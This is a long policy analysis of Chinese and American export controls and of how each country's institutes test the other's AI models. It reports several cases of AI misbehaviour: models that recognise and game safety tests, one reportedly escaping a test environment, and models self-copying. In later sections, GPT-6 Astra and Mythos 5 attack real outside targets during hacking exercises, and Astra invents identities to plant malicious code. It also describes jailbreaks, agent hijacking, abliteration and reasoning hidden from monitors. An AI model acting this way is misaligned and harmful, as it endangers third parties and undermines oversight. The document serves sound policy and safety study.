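China keeps a catalogue of export-controlled technologies. Companies cannot export those on its prohibited list and need a licence to export those on its restricted list, as Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* explains. AI entered the catalogue in 2020, when the commerce ministry added speech and text recognition and personalised recommendations during the dispute over a forced sale of TikTok, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020).

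On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 more AI technologies, six of them prohibited and 17 restricted. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that these are only proposals. Comments were due by 15 November, and the entries have no force until the ministries publish a final catalogue.

National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) sets out which large models the restricted list would cover. A model would qualify by meeting any one of three tests:

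1. Its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train it.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters, which are roughly the numbers that make up its weights.
3. It ranks in the global top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, met the second test, but none of DeepSeek's did. The third test is the loosest, because the rankings can concern safety, training efficiency or number of calls as well as overall performance, and the draft does not name a ranking body. An official who wanted the rules to cover DeepSeek's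 next model could probably find a ranking that places it in the top ten.

For a foreign tester, the most important distinction is between using a model and receiving it. In answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry explained that the question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Applied to what a tester might ask for, this standard gives roughly the following results.

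| What the tester gets | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers from a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls on large models |
| Answers from a copy on the developer's own servers abroad | Moving the copy is an export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Unpublished weights, checkpoints or source code of a restricted model | An export that needs a licence |
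| Weights that anyone can already download | Outside the controls |
| A copy of a model trained on "core data", China's most sensitive class | No licence available |

Under the draft, a Chinese open-weight developer might find it easier to release a restricted model to the whole world than to give it to CAISI alone. Publishing the model's weights for the first time would count as an export, but the ministry proposes automatic licences for this, so a company could in effect file and publish. The ministry's list of cases that qualify for automatic licences does not include giving CAISI the same weights a few weeks before publication.

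Officials who wanted to allow a test could perhaps license it as another kind of activity. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* lists joint research with overseas resources and work on international standards among the cases for automatic licensing. The ministry also said that China favours dialogue and cooperation on AI with other countries, based on mutual respect and equality, but it did not mention safety testing by foreign governments.

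Although the list is still a draft, exporters have had to register since 16 October before exporting anything on it, and they must judge for themselves whether their technology is covered. Licensing weights for use abroad is one of the activities that require registration. The company must declare who will receive the technology, in which country and for what use, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). National Law Review describes registration as a filing, not an approval. Still, a form naming an American government body as the recipient would give the ministry ample time to contact the company before the export.

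The draft could also hinder arrangements in which neither side hands over a model. It would prohibit the export of certain AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of some AI tools for finding software flaws. A serious hacking test contains similar technology. If Chinese and American testers agreed to run the same tests in their own countries, which is level three, the Chinese side might need a licence to share its test software and might be barred from sharing some of it. A written description of the method would be safer to send, provided that it did not amount to instructions for building the tool.

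### A Chinese laboratory that wants an American test

Suppose Moonshot has trained a closed model with more than two trillion parameters. It hopes to sell American companies access to the model and thinks a CAISI report would reassure them.

The easiest option is to give CAISI's staff an account to query the model on Moonshot's servers in China. According to the commerce ministry's explanation, this needs no technology-export licence under the current rules or the draft. Moonshot has to consent, and CAISI has to agree to do the work. The remaining legal obstacle is on the American side. CAISI's staff may not type classified questions into a computer in Beijing, so they would have to use unclassified tests, which rules out the NSA's cyber benchmark.

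CAISI would probably also want a version of the model with its safeguards removed, which the ministry's answers do not address. They exempt services based on restricted models, but the exemption does not clearly extend to prohibited technology. If the version without safeguards were good at inventing malicious code, Moonshot's lawyers would have to consider whether offering it to foreigners counted as exporting technology on the prohibited list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also warns that a company must separately assess any controlled technical material it supplies with a service. Moonshot would be wise to get the ministry's view in writing.

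If CAISI asked for the weights under current rules, Moonshot would have to register the export. Once the draft took effect, it would need two approvals. Before serious negotiations, it would apply for a letter of intent from Beijing's municipal commerce department, which would review the technology with the science authorities. After signing an agreement, it would apply for the export licence. *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), a guide on the legal website Mondaq, describes this procedure and adds that officials decide case by case without publishing the outcomes, and that few companies have applied for and obtained a licence. Moonshot would therefore have almost no precedents to go by.

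American testers could instead examine the weights in Beijing. The technology catalogue might not apply, since the weights would stay in China, though testers who took detailed technical notes home would weaken that argument. China's Export Control Law separately controls goods and technology with military uses. *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), another guide on Mondaq, says that under this law, supplying a controlled item to a foreign person counts as an export even if the item never leaves the country. It also cites reports from July that regulators were discussing graded controls on frontier models with the main Chinese AI companies. If Beijing put such models on its military-use list, a visit would need a licence too.

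Moonshot could not avoid these rules by handing over the model through a subsidiary in Singapore. ChinaTalk reports that the Chinese start-up Manus moved there before agreeing in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, but a security review in Beijing still led to the deal's reversal. Under the draft, officials could stop a similar sale on export-control grounds alone.

Only a few of these obstacles are outright bans. Moonshot could not export a model trained on core data, and it could not hand over classified material on its own authority. Officials in Beijing can approve nearly everything else, so a refusal would be a political choice. A company also gets little protection from a technology's absence from the catalogue, because the commerce ministry can temporarily restrict unlisted technologies with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet.

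### American controls on foreign access

The Commerce Department's export rules cover sending controlled technology abroad and showing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. In January 2025 the Biden administration used these rules to require licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration rescinded that requirement in May 2025. ChinaTalk points out that its threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Beijing is now proposing.

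Without that control, a closed model's weights don't need a licence just because the model is powerful. Other controls still apply, depending on who receives the technology and how they might use it. Companies need a licence to send almost anything covered by the rules to an organisation on the department's Entity List, and they usually don't get one. In March 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which runs its own programme for evaluating models, to the list. Further restrictions apply to Chinese military and intelligence users. The department can also write to a company to require a licence for a particular product or customer on certain national-security grounds.

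In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the restrictions were later lifted, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Other accounts describe a ban or an order, which matters legally because a company may decline a request but not an order. In either version, the government interrupted ordinary use by people who never received the weights. The Chinese draft does not restrict that kind of access.

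Lifting the restrictions did not give Chinese testers access, because the companies themselves block them. OpenAI has blocked connections from China to its API since July 2024. Anthropic does not offer Claude there, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese firms. These are business terms, so either company could make an exception for a testing institute without asking Congress or a court, though it would be foolish to do so without asking the White House.

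### A Chinese institute at an American laboratory

In the reverse case, a civilian Chinese institute asks Anthropic for two weeks with an unreleased model. The permissions it would need depend on whether it tests from Beijing or sends people to San Francisco.

| Permission | Who grants it | When the institute needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Anthropic | Always |
| An American export licence | The Commerce Department, usually in consultation with the Defense, State and Energy departments | If the institute is on the Entity List or has a military or intelligence role, if another control covers the technology, or if the department has imposed a special requirement |
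| Visas | The State Department | If its testers come in person |
| A Chinese export licence | A provincial commerce department | Under the October draft, if the testers bring restricted tools for finding software flaws |

A civilian institute not on the Entity List that only typed in questions from Beijing might need only Anthropic's consent. But the Commerce Department could step in, as it did in June, and the White House's unpublished framework might forbid the sharing. The institute also could not see the model's results on the NSA's benchmark, because they would presumably be classified and Anthropic has no power to disclose them.

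Both CAISI and the office that handles export licences belong to the Commerce Department. If the administration wanted to admit Chinese testers, the commerce secretary could settle much of the paperwork within the department, though other departments would have a say in the licence. The law gives officials wide discretion to admit them, but it is hard to see who in Washington would want to, given what Bessent has said about Chinese models and attacks.

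Even a willing US administration could not make Anthropic take part, because no general law lets the president order a developer to submit a model to anyone. Officials could press the company, as they pressed OpenAI over GPT-5.6, but if it refused to admit a Chinese institute, they would have no licence to revoke. Beijing has more leverage, since a Chinese company needs its regulators' goodwill to launch a public AI service. If Trump and Xi signed an agreement on reciprocal testing, Xi could probably get Moonshot to take part, while Trump would have to persuade Anthropic or get a law through Congress.

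## Tests already run on the other country's models without its consent

The US government already tests Chinese models without asking, by downloading their published weights. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both work this way. Chinese researchers can do the same with American open-weight models, but they learn less because the strongest American models are closed.

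This kind of testing falls outside the six-level scale because it involves no agreement. It still gives Washington much of what level five would provide, but only after a model is released. The more Washington can learn this way, the less reason it has to offer Beijing anything in return for access.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, after Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to study them. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

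The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets a model past its refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. In CAISI's tests, agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow these instructions. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

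In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. The model solved 40% of one set of hacking tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Kimi agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, so a tester who worked only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

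By May 2026 CAISI was expressing the gap between the two countries' models in months. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used a statistical method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model succeeds at a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when ability equals difficulty.

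CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times as good. On a task where DeepSeek has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put the lag at eight months because DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

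DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. A later evaluation shows that most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, with DeepSeek's and three American ones. Scores are percentages of the available marks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
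|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: build attacks on the software inside Chrome | 21.4 | not given | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA: answer advanced science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME: solve school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

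The Chinese models match or slightly beat Opus 4.8 in science and mathematics but trail it in software and hacking. The overall lag would be shorter if the average gave more weight to mathematics, and it might be different if the average counted only hacking. CAISI chose to weight its five domains equally, which is reasonable. To its credit, it fixed the list of tests before it saw DeepSeek's results.

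PortBench is also a secret test that CAISI built itself. Secrecy stops developers from training on the questions, which may be why Chinese models do worse on it than on public tests. But it also means that nobody in Beijing can check the result. Any arrangement in which one country accepts the other's test reports (level four) would have this problem, because the secrecy that makes a test hard to cheat on also makes it hard for outsiders to verify.

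The findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed, which makes them more believable than one-sided findings would have been. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused when CAISI had it work on building an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

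CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. A likely advantage is that Z.ai never saw the questions. The disadvantage is that CAISI did not test the product Z.ai's customers use, and CAISI warns that the service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. In its published tests, it left GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them through a procedure called abliteration. CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily the model could be misused.

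### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

The evaluation of Kimi K3 came closest to a review before release. Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline, so in principle Moonshot could still have withheld the weights if the results had been alarming.

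Kimi K3's results were not especially alarming, at least compared with those of the American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench. In 41 tries, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The best American models achieved it 20 times on average. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

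In one of ten attempts, though, Kimi K3 took over the whole network. The model's safeguards did not hinder the attempts. The institutes conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Real networks should be harder to take over, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

In this quick evaluation, the institutes ran only a selection of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and they based their overall hacking score for the model on ExploitBench alone. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) points out that the American models in the comparison, which averaged 76.2%, are unnamed. A reader in China therefore cannot tell which models they were or whether they were on sale. GLM-5.2 also scored 24% on ExploitBench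 in this evaluation and 21.4% two weeks earlier, presumably because the set-up differed. The difference is small, but a treaty with a fixed threshold would have to specify which score counted.

*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article in The Decoder, suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because a model trained on another's answers will not learn much about hacking if the original refuses to answer, or if its developer reserves the strongest version for selected customers.

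### How far behind the Chinese models are

UK AISI, which also tests American models by arrangement with their developers, measured the gap separately in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had ten runs at "The Last Ones" and five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from novice level to work for an expert with more than ten years' experience.

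On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models from most of 2025. It regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. It also says it probably underestimated the Chinese models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

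The two governments' results agree fairly well where they overlap. Both put GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek covers five subjects and UK AISI's five-month figure covers short hacking tasks, so the figures do not conflict. Such agreement is possible because both institutes could download the same weights. A Chinese institute could also run the public tests on them and confirm or dispute the American figures.

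More recent estimates suggest the gap may be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that it might reach nine months, because of tighter American controls on renting chips in Asia and better defences against distillation. This forecast is based on several press reports and is much less reliable than a test.

Early access to Chinese models is less valuable to Washington because they lag American models by half a year. If the best American models could break into a certain kind of network in the spring, CAISI can expect, without seeing any unreleased Chinese weights, that Chinese models will be able to do so by the autumn or winter. UK AISI similarly describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. However, such forecasts cover general ability and cannot show whether a particular model has weak safeguards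 or an unusual tendency to leave its test environment.

### What downloading the weights does not reveal

A tester who downloads the published weights gets the finished model but not earlier versions from the same training run, the training data, or more capable models the company keeps for its own use. Some of the most worrying American incidents of 2026 happened during training and internal testing, and outsiders could not have found them by examining a released model.

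Chinese companies publish few safety test results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases from nine large Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of the releases, or 3.6%, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Only nine had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis stresses that the companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and that counting every size and version of a model separately affects the percentages.

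Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, read Chinese laboratories' technical papers for signs of trouble. The papers describe agents that exploited network access they already had and, in some cases, crashed the company's own systems. None reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment. Since 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so Beijing may know of incidents that Washington cannot discover by downloading Chinese models. Only an exchange of results (level two) would reveal them.

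Z.ai's behaviour suggests how hard that could be. It kept a public list of software flaws that its newer model, GLM-5.3, had found, and said all of them were already known. Colville reports that Z.ai later removed the list from its website and now says future findings will go through state databases.

Testers can also miss problems in a model they have. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good safety score is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Having the weights helps, because testers can then run many disguised versions of a test and examine what happens inside the model.

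In a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited press reports that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment that month, while outside researchers were testing it, and reached the open internet (Khanna, 2026). The joint assessment in July had not mentioned such behaviour. A longer test before release might have caught it earlier, when Moonshot could still have done something about it.

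### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have tested American models too. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the software tools to make working copies of themselves. Llama succeeded in half of the trials and Qwen in nine out of ten. The team said this crossed a red line, which is a strong description, since the models had been told to copy themselves and given the tools to do it. The team tested the American and Chinese models in the same way and did not need Meta's help.

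The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a broader study in July 2025. It covered Chinese and American models, some of them closed, and followed a risk framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. The researchers looked at seven dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-copying. For each, they set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at which developers should stop.

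No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for hacking either, though the tests were run well before Mythos Preview. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that models had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. In November 2025, Concordia AI launched a public monitoring platform that scores dozens of Chinese, American and European models on similar dangers.

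These studies are old by the field's standards, but they are relevant to what the two sides could discuss at level one. They covered hacking and biological weapons, which CAISI tests for, and loss of control, which worries both governments. A Chinese delegation would bring its own test methods to a meeting on the subject.

Chinese testers have trouble getting access to American models. They can download OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public, but not closed models such as GPT-5.5. Both OpenAI and Anthropic bar users in China, so a Chinese institute needs a foreign account or a middleman, and the developer can cut off its access at any time. The institute would also see only the public version, with its safeguards on. CAISI gets closed American models without those safeguards and Chinese weights for free, so the present arrangement heavily favours Washington.

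Chinese officials have also issued warnings about American AI products. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. That case concerned hardware, but it shows that a Chinese regulator, like an American one, can use a security concern to put public pressure on a foreign company.

### How the two sides use the findings

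American officials presented CAISI's first evaluation as a victory. In the press release, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's figures may well be right, but a Chinese official who read that would struggle to see the agency as a neutral examiner. The findings also went out of date quickly. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek cost more to use than a comparable American model, but by May 2026 it found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven tests.

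Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington still worry that China is catching up or has some hidden advantage. She thinks the anxiety is largely psychological. If so, even perfect information about Chinese models would not make people in Washington feel much safer.

In November a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Khanna says that CAISI has stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda, and he cites reports that officials blocked some of its assessments. If Washington withholds its findings about published Chinese models, it seems unlikely to give Beijing results about unreleased American ones.

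The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, wants faster and more regular tests, and proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. CAISI and UK AISI spent seven days on a partial test of Kimi K3, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after that model's release, so 72 hours would allow little more than a preliminary assessment.

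A Chinese translation of the proposal, carried by the website 虎嗅网 as *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), appeared in September with a hostile introduction. The editors treat the alleged security threats as a pretext for holding China back. The introduction is not a Chinese government statement, but officials who share that view would probably see a request for earlier access as an attempt to get material to use against China sooner.

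Uninvited tests also probably do little to improve the models. CAISI's agreements with American companies are supposed to lead to voluntary improvements, and the companies' engineers can ask the testers what went wrong. A Chinese developer gets a public report with a political message. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025, but this is poor evidence that CAISI's criticism had any effect, because a different company made GLM-5.2 and had commercial reasons to fix a well-known weakness.

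### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the talks on AI in New York, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, since 2024, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

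The alleged method was distillation. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the agencies say the companies sent requests through several channels to get around American bans, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

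The White House had made a broader accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in the year. The agencies also argue that distillation improves Chinese "military and cyberattack capabilities", as quoted in Rozen and Vicens' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026).

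China denied all of it the next day. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said that China's progress came from self-reliance and asked Washington to stop making false accusations. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Beijing had made its own accusation in July, which AFP reported in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

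The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. But the American complaint is about copying someone else's model against its terms of use, which the ministry's reply does not really address. The American agencies, in turn, have an interest in explaining Chinese success as theft. How much of that success comes from copying remains uncertain, despite Bessent's remarks about the Chinese never getting ahead.

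Reciprocal testing is difficult because a thorough test looks a lot like distillation. The tester asks a very large number of difficult questions and keeps the answers. UK AISI's limits for its short hacking tasks allow up to 875 million tokens per model (70 tasks, five attempts each, 2.5 million tokens per attempt), and ten runs at "The Last Ones" allow another billion. One government's hacking test could therefore reach nearly two billion tokens. For comparison, the six companies are accused of taking billions of tokens over about two years.

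The comparison is rough, because those are upper limits and much of the total is probably text that the model rereads at each step, which is of little use to a distiller. Still, Anthropic could not tell a Chinese tester from a Chinese distiller by the number of questions alone. A tester would also receive a version with fewer safeguards, which would give answers on hacking that a distiller could not get from the public product. American companies would therefore want a say over who keeps the answers, and a promise from Beijing would hardly satisfy them while Washington believes that Beijing knew about the copying.

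The dispute makes American access to Chinese models less frightening. Chinese open-weight developers give their models away, so an American tester who copied one before its release would gain little beyond early access. Moonshot would lose a few weeks' secrecy, while Anthropic could lose an advantage it spent billions of dollars to build.

### If China keeps its best models closed

All of this testing depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights, and some already withhold them. Alibaba has released many open models but offered its largest model of September 2025, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services, and ByteDance has long kept its main Doubao models closed. The House committees argue in their report that open release is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, and that "the monetization phase has begun". If they are right, more companies may charge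 for their best models and keep the weights private.

It is much less certain that Beijing wants to force such a change. Regulators were reportedly discussing graded controls on frontier models in July, but the commerce ministry's October draft would offer automatic licences for the first publication of restricted weights, which would be odd if the government intended to end the practice. The evidence so far points to commercial decisions by individual companies, along with a legal tool that officials could tighten later.

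If Chinese models were closed, CAISI could still test them as a customer, much as it could have used Z.ai's service. But the developer would see the questions and could close the account or change the model between tests. CAISI also could not study the weights, remove the safeguards, or confirm that it was testing the same model everyone else was using. The partial assessment of Kimi K3 gives some idea of what such testing would produce.

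Closed models are also less dangerous in one respect, because the company can withdraw them or block users who misuse them. The US government would lose access to Chinese models just as their makers gained more control over them. That would make Chinese cooperation more useful, because Moonshot alone could correct a fault in its models, and the US would need the Chinese government to make it do so.

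Each side would then need the other's permission to examine its best models. An agreement at level five would look more like a fair trade than it does today, because the United States would be asking for something it could not download. But if the Chinese government had told its companies to keep their weights secret, it would presumably have done so to keep them from foreigners, especially American testers.

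## How other governments already review foreign models

British officials already test unreleased American models, with the developers' consent and often with the safeguards switched off. The United States, but not China, was a founding member of a network of governments that practise running the same tests together. Since August 2026 the European Union has also had the legal power to demand access to a model, whatever its developer's home country.

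### British tests of American models

The British arrangement rests partly on an agreement between governments. On 2 April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to UK AISI. Later that year they published their first joint pre-release tests, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. This is level five of the scale, where governments test each other's models, except that the access runs almost entirely one way. Even Britain's best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

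British testing changed an American product in 2025. From May to August, UK AISI tried to get past the protections against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request. OpenAI describes a cycle in which UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The British testers had versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and could read the reasoning of the system that monitors for dangerous conversations. They found more than a dozen weaknesses, and in response OpenAI changed the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters, according to Burges Salmon, a British law firm.

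The British government also wants the results for its own use. UK AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* says the institute had to find out whether the model was a step change in hacking ability and where the risk lay. It could compare Mythos Preview with older models because it had been running the same kinds of test since 2023. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles and was the first to take over an entire simulated company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded bank. UK AISI says it tracks such progress to help governments prepare, and that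 it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses.

UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which was released the same spring. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI provided. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

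On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical", its highest level, for hacking. UK AISI tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In some cases it invented false identities and made useful contributions to a software project so that the maintainers would later accept malicious code. The internet and the maintainers were also simulated, and Astra sometimes detected this, so it might behave better or worse in the real world.

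UK AISI also found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out. Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person 31 minutes with about a 50% success rate, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, reached that rate only on problems that take a person under four minutes. UK AISI did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors, and it made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. It could not complete its tests on longer tasks and said limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

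OpenAI released Astra anyway and published these findings in the system card. It justified the decision with its own tests, in which Astra stayed within security limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol had. UK AISI has no legal power to delay a release, and no rule guarantees it a minimum period of access to a model. Apollo Research, a private organisation that also tested Astra, had access for three days and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. A Chinese institute with the same terms as UK AISI could report a fault to OpenAI but could not make the company delay a release until it fixed the fault.

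### The test that got out

In July 2026, a British test caused the kind of incident it was supposed to help prevent. On the 25th, UK AISI began a hacking exercise with GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The models had to break into three connected simulated networks, and their instructions named several other systems as off limits. UK AISI had given them live internet access to match the conditions a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it says it can do as a "trusted testing partner".

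On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI eventually counted 19 actions outside the exercise, some directed at real people and organisations. OpenAI attributes two to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another laboratory's model, which Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies as Mythos 5. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the detection, and the public on 4 August.

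The relationship survived, and within weeks OpenAI gave Astra to UK AISI for testing. The institute has since published an account of the security changes it made. It is hard to imagine the same patience with a Chinese state institute. American investigators would have found an American model, with its safeguards off, attacking real computers from a Chinese government network, and they would have had to decide whether to believe it was an accident. An agreement on reciprocal testing would create more opportunities for the kind of misunderstanding that the US-China incident channel is meant to clear up.

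### What Britain gives in return

Britain provides American companies with skilled testers and usually keeps any fault they find private until the company has had time to fix it. UK AISI says it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, and companies would generally rather hear about them from a friendly government than from a criminal. The institute also publishes much of its testing software for anyone to use. The US government gets a partner with far more money than CAISI.

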